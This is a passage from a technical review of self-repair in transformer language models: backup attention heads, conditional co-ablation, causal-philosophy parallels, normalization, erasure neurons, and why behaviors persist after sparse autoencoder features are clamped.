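which is 4 for the either-suffices and primary–backup pairs and 0 for the additive pair. For an AND gate worth 4, it is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. For the name movers and their backups, taken as two groups, the table above gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint loss equals the separate losses plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Single ablations measure none of these terms.

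The same researchers measured how each documented backup's effect changes when the name movers are removed by replacing their outputs with those from matching prompts that contain three different names. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) contributed 0.05 to the score before the removal and 0.31 afterward. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24, so it hurt performance on the task until the name movers were removed, then helped. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect in both conditions, which by this measure makes them additive contributors rather than backups.

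Interactions can also reverse the effect of a large group of heads. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Losing the other 118 heads raises the score by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone, but lowers it by 1.44 when the circuit is working.

These effects explain why automated searches for circuits give unstable results. Most searches start from a normal run and ablate parts one by one. When either of two parts is enough on its own (an OR gate), such a search can discard whichever it tests first, since ablating that part causes no loss, and must then keep the other. Chen and colleagues prove that searches of this kind recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Faster methods, which estimate each part's effect from gradients instead of ablating it, find neither part of an OR gate.

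The reverse procedure starts from a run on an altered prompt, where the behavior does not occur, and restores one component's normal output at a time. It finds both components when either one suffices, since each brings back the full 4, but it misses parts of AND gates. In the indirect-object circuit, removing the name mover 9.9 from a normal run lowers the score by only 0.29, while restoring it in an altered run raises the score by 2.58. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern and have almost no effect when restored alone.

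Restoration does not help with a fully dormant backup either, because its normal output is zero and restoring that output changes nothing. Benchmarks may also make search methods look better than they are. Many use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between a component and the rest of the model in 99 of 129 such programs.

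### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a method, conditional co-ablation, to find backups without testing every combination. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then measures how much every other head matters, once with S working and once with S ablated, and ranks the heads by the increase. Write z for the logits of a normal run, and put ablated parts in parentheses:

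effect of u with S present = z − z(u)

effect of u with S removed = z(S) − z(S, u)

score of u = size of the effect with S removed − size of the effect with S present

The "size" of a logit change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the model normally gives it and the result averaged over prompts. This measure gives little weight to changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens and ignores equal shifts in all logits.

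Suppose only two tokens are possible and each normally has a probability of 50%. Changing one logit by 4 then has an effect of size 4, and changing it by 2 has an effect of size 1. If A is the primary set, a backup B has no effect before A is removed and an effect of size 4 afterward, so it scores 4. An additive B has an effect of size 1 both times, so it scores 0, as does an irrelevant component. In a pair where either member suffices, the second member also scores 4, so the score detects hidden redundancy but doesn't identify which kind it is.

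After removing the three name movers, 141 heads remain, and scoring them takes 283 runs through the prompts beyond the normal one. It would be cheaper to study the intact model more closely, but Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their proof constructs a model with the output

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where q is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is gone, b is the activation of a backup, and w is a push toward some token. Another component, n, has no influence on the output. Both b and n normally have an activation of 1. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so changing or ablating the backup does nothing, and the same is true of n. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup removes the whole push, while ablating n still does nothing. An analyst who records each part's activation, single-ablation effect and gradient in the intact model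 gets identical figures for b and n. No score computed from those figures can rank the backup higher.

The proof shows that such backups are possible but not how common they are. It also covers only measurements of one part at a time. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups can be identified without ablation by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers. This works almost as well as co-ablation.

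A second proof connects the score to interactions. The effect of ablating S and u together is the sum of all the separate effects and interactions among the ablated components. Subtracting the effect of ablating S alone cancels every term that does not involve u, leaving u's own effect plus all its interactions with one or more members of S. With three primaries there are seven such interactions, and the method captures their total without measuring any of them separately. Since the terms can have opposite signs, large interactions may cancel and leave a small total.

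### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight documented backups. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup from that group ranks above a randomly chosen head outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
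| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Increase in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| The same increase, after removing matched wrong sets | 0.40 |

For the last row, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, size of the change in the output, and depth in the model. Removing these sets gave rankings somewhat worse than chance. To reveal the backups, the analyst therefore has to remove the right heads, not just cause similar damage.

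The method's ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. The comparison also favors the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after the same knockout. To address this, Gong and colleagues chose a second reference set of five heads using attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model, and the method reached an AUC of 0.983 on that set.

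They also tested whether adding the heads the method found makes the circuit respond more like the whole model when the name movers are removed. Adding the top eight heads reduced the difference between the two responses, or incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. But adding heads chosen only by their effect after the knockout reduced it further, to 0.18, even though this ranking found far fewer of the documented backups. Reducing incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads. In a second test, they removed the method's eight heads along with the name movers and compared the scores with those after removing the documented backups. The scores differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, so the match is only modestly better than chance.

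The evidence from other models is weaker. The researchers tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set in each model was its four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Removing ten more heads chosen by co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. But removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the co-ablation choices in three of the eight models, and the best intact-model method did about as well as co-ablation on average. The test also can't distinguish backups from heads that were important all along, because it measures total damage.

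The method's main limit is that the analyst must already know at least part of the primary set. One name mover was enough to give an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, and using the circuit's induction heads as the primary set gave 0.36. When the primary set is wrong, the method still returns a ranking and doesn't indicate the error.

The primary component can be as hard to find as its backup, because ablating a primary doesn't change the output if the backup fully compensates. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring their direct effects on the output, which would not reveal a primary that acts mainly through later components.

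### What "the cause of the behavior" can mean

Philosophers have long struggled with the same problem. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and that chains of such dependence link causes to their effects. Single ablation applies this test of dependence to a network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised his theory fairly radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have produced the same effect.

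In a standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. If both rocks hit at once, the outcome is overdetermined, and the bottle would still have broken with only one of the throws. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies both ideas to neural networks. Overdetermination corresponds to two components that are each enough to produce an effect, and preemption corresponds to a primary component with a backup.

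In a case of preemption, ablation finds the primary component only if the backup is partial. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name movers slightly lowers performance. With a full backup, ablating the primary changes nothing, so Mueller's claim that ablation will find the primary and miss only the backup doesn't hold there. Mueller is right, though, that preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because an analyst who has found one part can remove it and look again. Overdetermination offers no such starting point. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of overdetermination in a large language model, since parallel contributions usually add up. Chen and colleagues have since reported OR gates in language models, but they find that these typically link backup paths, so simultaneous overdetermination may still be rare.

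A result can also depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the result depending on the earlier one. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, an answer may depend on a head that an early feature activates, yet ablating that feature may not change the answer.

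Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep Lewis's test but also apply it under altered circumstances. If one fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives, the loss depends on the first fire in a scenario where firefighters arrive between the two. Deciding which scenarios to allow is difficult, because without restrictions the second fire would also count as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets an analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's rock hits it. If Suzy had not thrown, and Billy's rock still had not hit, the bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

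This is close to how researchers measure a direct effect, by removing one component and holding the others at their normal outputs. In a primary–backup pair, holding B at zero and removing A eliminates the behavior, so A is a cause and B is not. For an either-suffices pair, what counts as a cause depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the description contains only A, B and the outcome, the cause is A and B together, and each is only part of it. If it also includes the component that subtracts the excess, the analyst can hold that component at −4. Removing A then leaves 4 − 4 = 0, so A is a cause by itself, as is B. Halpern considers this dependence on the description a strength, since an analyst who uses a more detailed description is interested in how the outcome came about.

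Holding everything else fixed can also mislead. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no danger without the bodyguard. Halpern acknowledges that the definition alone does not rule out this result. Similarly, when a later component erases an earlier one's signal, the earlier component has a large direct effect but makes no difference to the output.

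The components that explain a behavior may therefore not be the only ones an engineer has to remove to stop it. In a primary–backup pair, A caused the behavior, but if A is removed, B produces it instead. The engineer must remove B as well, even though B was not part of the cause by Halpern's definition.

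## What causes the compensation

Each component of a transformer computes its output from the residual stream by the same fixed rule, whether or not an analyst has ablated an earlier component. In a primary–backup pair, removing A affects B only by changing the residual stream that reaches B, since no separate mechanism detects the failure. Researchers have found several ways for this change to produce compensation, and they differ in how well they preserve an unwanted behavior.

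### Normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia-1B, where no other component can respond, Rushing and Nanda derive the formula

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

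Here S and S′ are the dividing factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is again the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale restores more than half of the loss.

How much the stream shortens depends on the direction of the head's output. If that output has length 1, the rest of the stream has length 10, and both point the same way, the whole stream has length 11. Removing the head gives a ratio of 1.1. If the two are at right angles, the stream has length √101, about 10.05, and the ratio is 1.005. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head with a large direct effect is closer to the first case, because other components are probably pushing toward the same token. They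 tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Across several models, they estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. The same average could also arise if normalization restored the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and very little on the rest. In the indirect-object experiments of Gupta and colleagues, normalization restored between 1% and 15% of the removed contribution, depending on the Pythia model. The formula predicts a smaller share there because the score in those experiments is the difference between two names' logits, which is only about 4 and leaves less to amplify.

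Normalization does little to preserve an unwanted behavior. Suppose the token in the first example is the unwanted one, and a harmless token has a logit of 14.8. If the scale is held fixed, ablating the head leaves the two at 14.5 and 14.8. With rescaling, they are at 14.79 and 15.10. The unwanted token has regained 0.29, but the harmless one still leads by about 0.3. Normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor (apart from a constant that some models add), so it can't change which token ranks first. An engineer who measures self-repair on a single logit may therefore find a lot of it even when the fix has worked.

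Normalization also does not explain backup heads. When Gong and colleagues held the normalizing factors at their normal values, the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small still showed about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects.

### Erasure and copy suppression

Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If an analyst ablates the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel and stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula for self-repair gives −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

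The ablation has removed everything that got past the erasure, so if the unwanted token is still the top prediction, other components are supplying the rest of its logit. Unlike a backup, a component that compensates by ending its erasure can restore only as much as it was subtracting.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of this erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, then found the neuron that compensated most on each of the tokens where that layer compensated most. In the normal run, this neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit, and after the ablation it did so less. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so an analyst looking only at the layer's total effect would have missed the erasure.

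A few neurons produce much of the compensation on any one token. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the most responsive one restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the responsible neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel out. An engineer therefore can't disable erasure by removing a fixed set of a few neurons.

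Attention heads can also erase. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which attends back to a token the model is already about to predict and lowers its logit. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Such a head uses what earlier heads have written to find its target. According to Gupta and colleagues, when McDougall and colleagues replaced the copying heads' signal in its input with a baseline, it attended about equally to both names. Damaging the copying heads therefore also weakens the suppression.

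Gupta and colleagues measured how much suppression there is to release. In GPT-2 XL, the suppression heads lowered the score by 0.41 logits in a normal run, and ablating the ten strongest copying heads released 0.32 logits of that suppression. Pythia-410M has about 1.1 logits of suppression, a quarter of its whole score, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model has only 0.2 logits, or 5%. The larger model has less suppression to release, which partly explains why it restored much less of its loss. The table breaks down, in logits, the repair in all six Pythia models after ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution.

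| Model size | Released suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Although these models share training data, they compensate differently. Released suppression accounted for most of the compensation in the smallest model and none in the next two, where other heads accounted for nearly all of it. A mechanism that explains self-repair in one model may therefore explain little of it in another.

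Repair also declined with model size in a second family, OPT. When the researchers rounded the copying heads' weights to 4 bits, 41% of the lost contribution reached the score in the 125-million-parameter model and 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. In Pythia, the share rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion. When they removed half of all the eligible heads at once, repair declined with size only if they chose sets that included many of the strongest copying heads. With random sets, it showed no steady trend.

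The researchers propose that small models show extra suppression because they overshoot and late suppression corrects it. Larger models would need less correction. When the researchers read off the prediction after each layer, the correct name's lead over the rival name rose above its final value and then fell back in the four smaller models. In the two largest, it peaked at the last layer. Overshoot and suppression also broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with the explanation. But the researchers did not intervene on training, and the overshoot disappears when they compare the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the rival name.

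### Correction between adjacent layers

If later parts routinely cancel earlier ones, the cancellation should be visible without any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues looked for it between whole layers by measuring the cosine similarity of the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both layers write vectors of the same length, this means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed partly the same way.

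Training produces the pattern. It was absent from a checkpoint of OLMo 7B taken 5% of the way through training and began to appear at about 21%. To test whether one layer responds to the one before, the researchers multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2. The opposition grew and shrank nearly in proportion. When they removed the earlier contribution entirely, the similarity turned positive, most strongly in the early layers, which means the next layer now wrote some of what was missing.

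A single fixed rule could produce both correction and apparent compensation. For example, a layer might always add 0.1 along some direction and subtract 0.3 times whatever the previous layer wrote there. When the previous layer writes 1, this layer contributes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, a correction. When the previous layer writes nothing, it contributes +0.1, which looks like compensation even though nothing in the layer has switched on.

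Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about that step because removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model into states that never occur in training or ordinary use, and because the compensation may come from separate mechanisms. The correction is also selective. When they approximated the next layer's response as linear, the strongest components of the earlier layer's output fell into two main groups. The next layer cancelled one group almost completely and amplified the other by about half. They suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

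Adjacent-layer correction is absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, where researchers have documented backup heads in the most detail. This is another reason to doubt that it is the general cause of self-repair.

### Standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from fixed responses of this kind. They use the dose scale described earlier, on which +1 is the main neuron's normal activation, −1 its activation on the partner statement and 0 the midpoint. Their law for any later unit is

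contribution = own + gain × dose

"Own" is what a unit contributes regardless of the main neuron, and "gain" is how strongly the unit responds to the main neuron. A unit with negative gain is called a counterweight, and one with positive gain is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

| Dose | Counterweight (own −0.2, gain −0.6) | Relay (own 0.1, gain 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
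| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The rows between the first and last show that the counterweight responds in the same steady way throughout. An analyst who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that it opposed the answer until the main signal was lost, then switched to supporting it. An ordinary ablation gives only one point on this scale besides the normal run, which is not enough to distinguish a steady response from a switch.

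Of the 81 later units tested in the four models, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This count is limited evidence for the law because the test detects only whether a unit responds, not whether the response is a straight line. Better evidence comes from the held-out doses, where the fitted straight lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, though a slightly curved line predicted the same points better. The results therefore support a smooth and nearly straight response within the natural range, which is evidence against an abrupt switch in these units.

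The connections are also visible in the weights. Units whose input weights align more closely with the direction that the main neuron writes to tend to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not predict whether the gain is positive or negative.

Ahmad and colleagues find that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate. Setting a neuron to its value on another statement removes nothing from the residual stream, so the stream doesn't necessarily get shorter, and Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletion.

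How widely the law applies is uncertain. The main experiments cover a single true-or-false task and read the answer at one token. The researchers also selected the later units because their outputs raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold among other units.

### Recruited parts or released opposition

Researchers disagree about whether an ablation activates parts of the model that were idle or lifts an opposition that was already at work. They have applied both views to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

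Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant heads that the ablation activates. As they removed more of the name movers, the backups' response grew, while that of random heads stayed flat. When they removed all three name movers and held the documented backups at their normal outputs to keep them from responding, the score fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered the score by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The response of these heads accounts for much of the repair, but both tests would give the same results if the heads were a steady counterweight rather than dormant.

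Ahmad and colleagues took two of the name movers and shifted their outputs in steps toward their outputs on a prompt with the names swapped. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Five of the other six were heads they class as backups, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. They conclude that the reported backup behavior is the release of a coupling already active in the normal model.

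Neither description fits the backups well. As a group they already contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed a name mover, so they were neither dormant nor opposing the answer. A head with an own contribution of 0.2 and a gain of −0.1 supports the correct name by 0.1 in a normal run and by 0.2 when the name movers' signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight even though it supports the answer in both cases. The law describes how gradually such heads respond, but it doesn't determine whether "backup" is the right name for them.

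The two experiments also changed the name movers' output in different ways. At a dose of 0, the name movers no longer favor either name, but they still write a mixture of the two. Zero ablation removes their output entirely. If a backup responds when no name has been copied, it might react strongly to zero ablation and hardly at all to the exchange of names. Consistent with this, two of the heads classed as backups showed no measurable response to the exchange.

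A test by Gupta and colleagues distinguishes suppression heads from backup heads more clearly. They compared full ablation of the copying heads in the Pythia models with a path cut, which removes the copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The suppression heads suppressed less after the path cut, so they respond directly to what the copying heads write, as released opposition predicts. The backup heads contributed more after full ablation, but their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly after the path cut, so they must be responding to some wider change in the model.

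This rules out the simplest counterweight account of those backups, that each one reads the copying heads' output and offsets a fixed share of it. The law itself could still hold, because a steady response can pass through intermediate components. Ahmad and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. The second negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response to the name movers, but the response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 as well.

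Compensating parts can also compensate for each other. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response among the backup heads, which came to about 1.1 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held that head at its normal output, the score dropped by only 0.10. When they also held the two suppression heads, the score was 0.82 below normal, as if nothing had been repaired. Blocking one mechanism at a time can therefore make it look unimportant, just as ablating one member of a redundant pair does.

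A decisive experiment would scale the name movers' outputs down in small steps, without exchanging names or deleting whole heads, and record the documented backups at each step. Their total contribution rose by 1.11 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers completely. The two views predict different paths to that total:

| Name movers' remaining output | Rise if the response is steady | Rise if backups switch on below 25% |
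|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The small reductions matter most, because the predictions already differ there and the model is still close to its normal state. Different heads may follow different patterns. On present evidence, release explains the suppression heads and many erasure neurons, but whether it explains the backup heads is still disputed.

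Whether the compensating part is a counterweight or truly dormant matters to an engineer who wants to remove it too. Removing a counterweight changes the model's ordinary output because it is active in every normal run, but the engineer can detect it by weakening the main component even slightly. A truly dormant part would be safe to remove, at least on inputs where it stays dormant, but the engineer could detect it only after removing most of the main component.

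### Why training would produce compensation

Nobody ablates a model during ordinary use, so the ability to withstand ablation seems to waste parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Training rewards only better predictions. Explaining compensation therefore requires showing how it helps with prediction or learning, or why it arises as a side effect of something that does.

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup name movers, suspected that compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. But the Chinchilla-family model showed the Hydra effect without dropout, so dropout is not necessary. It could still strengthen compensation, and a fair test would compare models that differ only in dropout. For adjacent-layer correction, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may instead be linked to its absence, since the two families that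 lack it, GPT-2 and Phi, have dropout in their designs.

McGrath and colleagues replace the dropout theory with a conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which acts as a natural form of dropout, and that networks that tolerate the loss learn better. This would explain why a model never exposed to deliberate damage can cope with it, but they do not show that components break often enough during training to matter. Researchers could check training checkpoints for components that suddenly stop contributing and see whether backups form afterward.

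Rushing and Nanda favor a theory called iterative inference, though they describe it as speculative. On this theory, many layers do similar work, each adjusting the residual stream to reduce the remaining error in the model's prediction. If several heads in different layers can copy a name, the earliest usually copies it and also writes a signal that this has been done. Without that signal, a later head copies the name. Compensation would then be part of how work is normally divided within the model.

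Some of the researchers' observations fit this explanation. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. When the researchers gave the backups the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups started copying names on the indirect-object task too. But this is equivalent to deleting everything between the two groups, so it doesn't identify which missing output triggers the backups. The researchers also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium to the stream that feeds it, the head's contribution shrank in proportion to the amount added.

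Other evidence goes against the theory or limits it. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output. Heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, do not seem to be repaired at all, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads belong to a multistep procedure in which one layer depends on another, which is hard to describe as repeated drafting. If backups stay inactive because of a "done" signal in the copying heads' output, then hiding that output from them, as the path cut does, should make them start copying, but in the Pythia models it did not. The theory can be right only if the signal reaches the backups through some other component.

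Compensation may also come from learning to predict from damaged input. Real text contains typos, missing words and irrelevant passages, and a model that predicts well in spite of them must be able to use whatever evidence is left. That ability might help when an ablation removes evidence inside the model. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation, although they had never seen a corrupted sequence. A few intact numbers are enough to determine the rest of such a sequence, so learning to use this redundancy may be enough for recovery.

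Ablating half or even all of the eight heads in one layer also left the same models' accuracy on corrupted sequences close to its usual level, averaged over layers. However, Garg and Beck describe recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it, and they do not test whether the same components are responsible for both. Their models could be used to test this. Before further training on moderately corrupted sequences, accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of positions were corrupted. After that training, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted. If the two abilities share a cause, self-repair after ablation should have increased as well.

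Some compensation may be a side effect of mechanisms that need no separate explanation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had specifically learned self-repair, but then found that part of it comes from normalization, which rescales any stream that gets shorter. Erasure neurons and copy-suppression heads already have a plausible use in restraining predictions that earlier layers have pushed too far, and they restrain less when an ablation removes that push. Theories of origin are needed mainly for backup heads, which contribute more after an ablation but did not oppose the answer before it.

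## Why a behavior can survive the clamping of a sparse autoencoder feature

Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature changes the residual stream at one layer, as ablating a head or a neuron does, so later components can compensate in the same ways. A behavior can also survive without this compensation, because the autoencoder may divide a concept awkwardly among its features or leave part of it out.

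### Handles and bottlenecks

A feature is a causal handle on a behavior if changing the feature changes the behavior. It is a complete bottleneck if the behavior cannot occur while the feature stays at its clamped value. One successful intervention shows that a feature is a handle, but showing that it is a bottleneck means ruling out every other way the model could produce the behavior, which no finite set of prompts can do. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) draws this distinction and reports that suppressed behavior could return while the features stayed clamped.

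Suppose an unwanted token leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and features A and B each add 2 to its logit. Zeroing A leaves a lead of 1, so the model still picks the unwanted token. A contributes to the behavior but isn't necessary for it. The lead fell by exactly what A had added, so the behavior survived because the engineer clamped too little, not because of self-repair. Zeroing both features should put the token 1 behind its rival. If later components then add 2 back to its logit, the token leads by 1 again, and this time self-repair has preserved the behavior.

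| How the behavior survives | Do later components compensate? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Other features carry the concept | No | Incomplete target |
| The reconstruction error carries it | No | Incomplete target |
| A later layer or another token supplies it anyway | No | Incomplete target |
| A later layer supplies more of it after the clamp | Yes | Self-repair |
| Later components oppose it less after the clamp | Yes | Self-repair |

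An engineer can look for the rest of an incomplete target in the unclamped model. Self-repair appears only once the clamp is in place.

### Split and absorbed features

Autoencoder training does not always favor features that match human concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes two common results. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. For example, an autoencoder may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. A feature for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates once a separate feature for dates exists.

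The gaps arise because training favors few active features. Suppose the model represents a date as the sum of a "number" vector and a "date" vector. Two features could each supply one vector, but a single date feature can supply the whole sum, with one active feature instead of two. The number feature is then inactive on dates, so zeroing it there does nothing, even though the number vector is still in the residual stream. Similarly, an engineer might clamp a feature for insecure code and miss a narrower feature that has absorbed, say, hard-coded passwords. An audit without hard-coded passwords would not reveal the gap.

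*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, using features that indicate a word's first letter. To detect splitting, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a fixed number of features and checked whether allowing one more sharply improved performance. A second feature helped a lot for the letter L but made little difference for N, so the autoencoder had split "starts with L" between at least two features. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. A wider autoencoder may therefore make it harder to find every feature that an engineer needs to clamp.

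Some concepts involve a very large number of features. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that could switch the country Gemma-2-2B names for a city, for example from France to Japan when the prompt is about Paris. Of about 65,000 features, the search selected 2,828 in one type of autoencoder and 12,900 in another. These sets cover many cities and countries, so no single answer depends on every feature in them, but an engineer could not remove this kind of knowledge by clamping only a handful of features.

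### The reconstruction error

The usual method of clamping a feature leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the residual stream, along with any part of a concept that the autoencoder missed. Clamping more features from the same autoencoder does not remove either.

The error can contain information that affects behavior. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialized autoencoders to capture rare concepts that a general one misses. In a classifier of professional biographies, the additional features accounted for some of what the general autoencoder had left in its error. It is harder to say how much of a given behavior depends on the error. An error that holds a third of the variance in the activations could contain all of the information behind a behavior or none of it, because variance measures how much the activations differ between tokens, not how much those differences affect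 a particular output.

### Later layers and other tokens

Clamping a feature at one layer cannot stop a later layer from computing the same concept from other information in the residual stream. If the later layer would have done so without the clamp, the concept had two sources and the engineer clamped only one. Self-repair occurs when the later layer contributes more because of the clamp.

A behavior can also survive because the model still has the relevant information at other token positions. Suppose a feature for a topic is active on the fifth and twentieth tokens of a prompt, and an engineer clamps it only on the twentieth, where the model is about to answer. The topic's vector is still in the residual stream at the fifth token, and an attention head in a later layer can copy it to the twentieth. Clamping the feature wherever it is active prevents this, but attention heads can still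 copy information about the topic from tokens where some other feature represents it.

The evidence that later layers restore a clamped feature is weaker than the evidence that they compensate for ablated heads and neurons. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), an early attempt to use clamping as a fix, left the effect of its clamps on related features in later layers for future work. Features probably have backups too, since GPT-2 small has backup heads and larger models have neurons that compensate, but researchers have measured backup features far less often.

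### Released opposition

Counterweights and adjacent-layer correction respond to what is in the residual stream, so they should oppose a vector in the same way whether an analyst attributes it to a head or to a feature. Zeroing the feature should then remove that opposition and make up for part of the lost effect, as ablating a head does.

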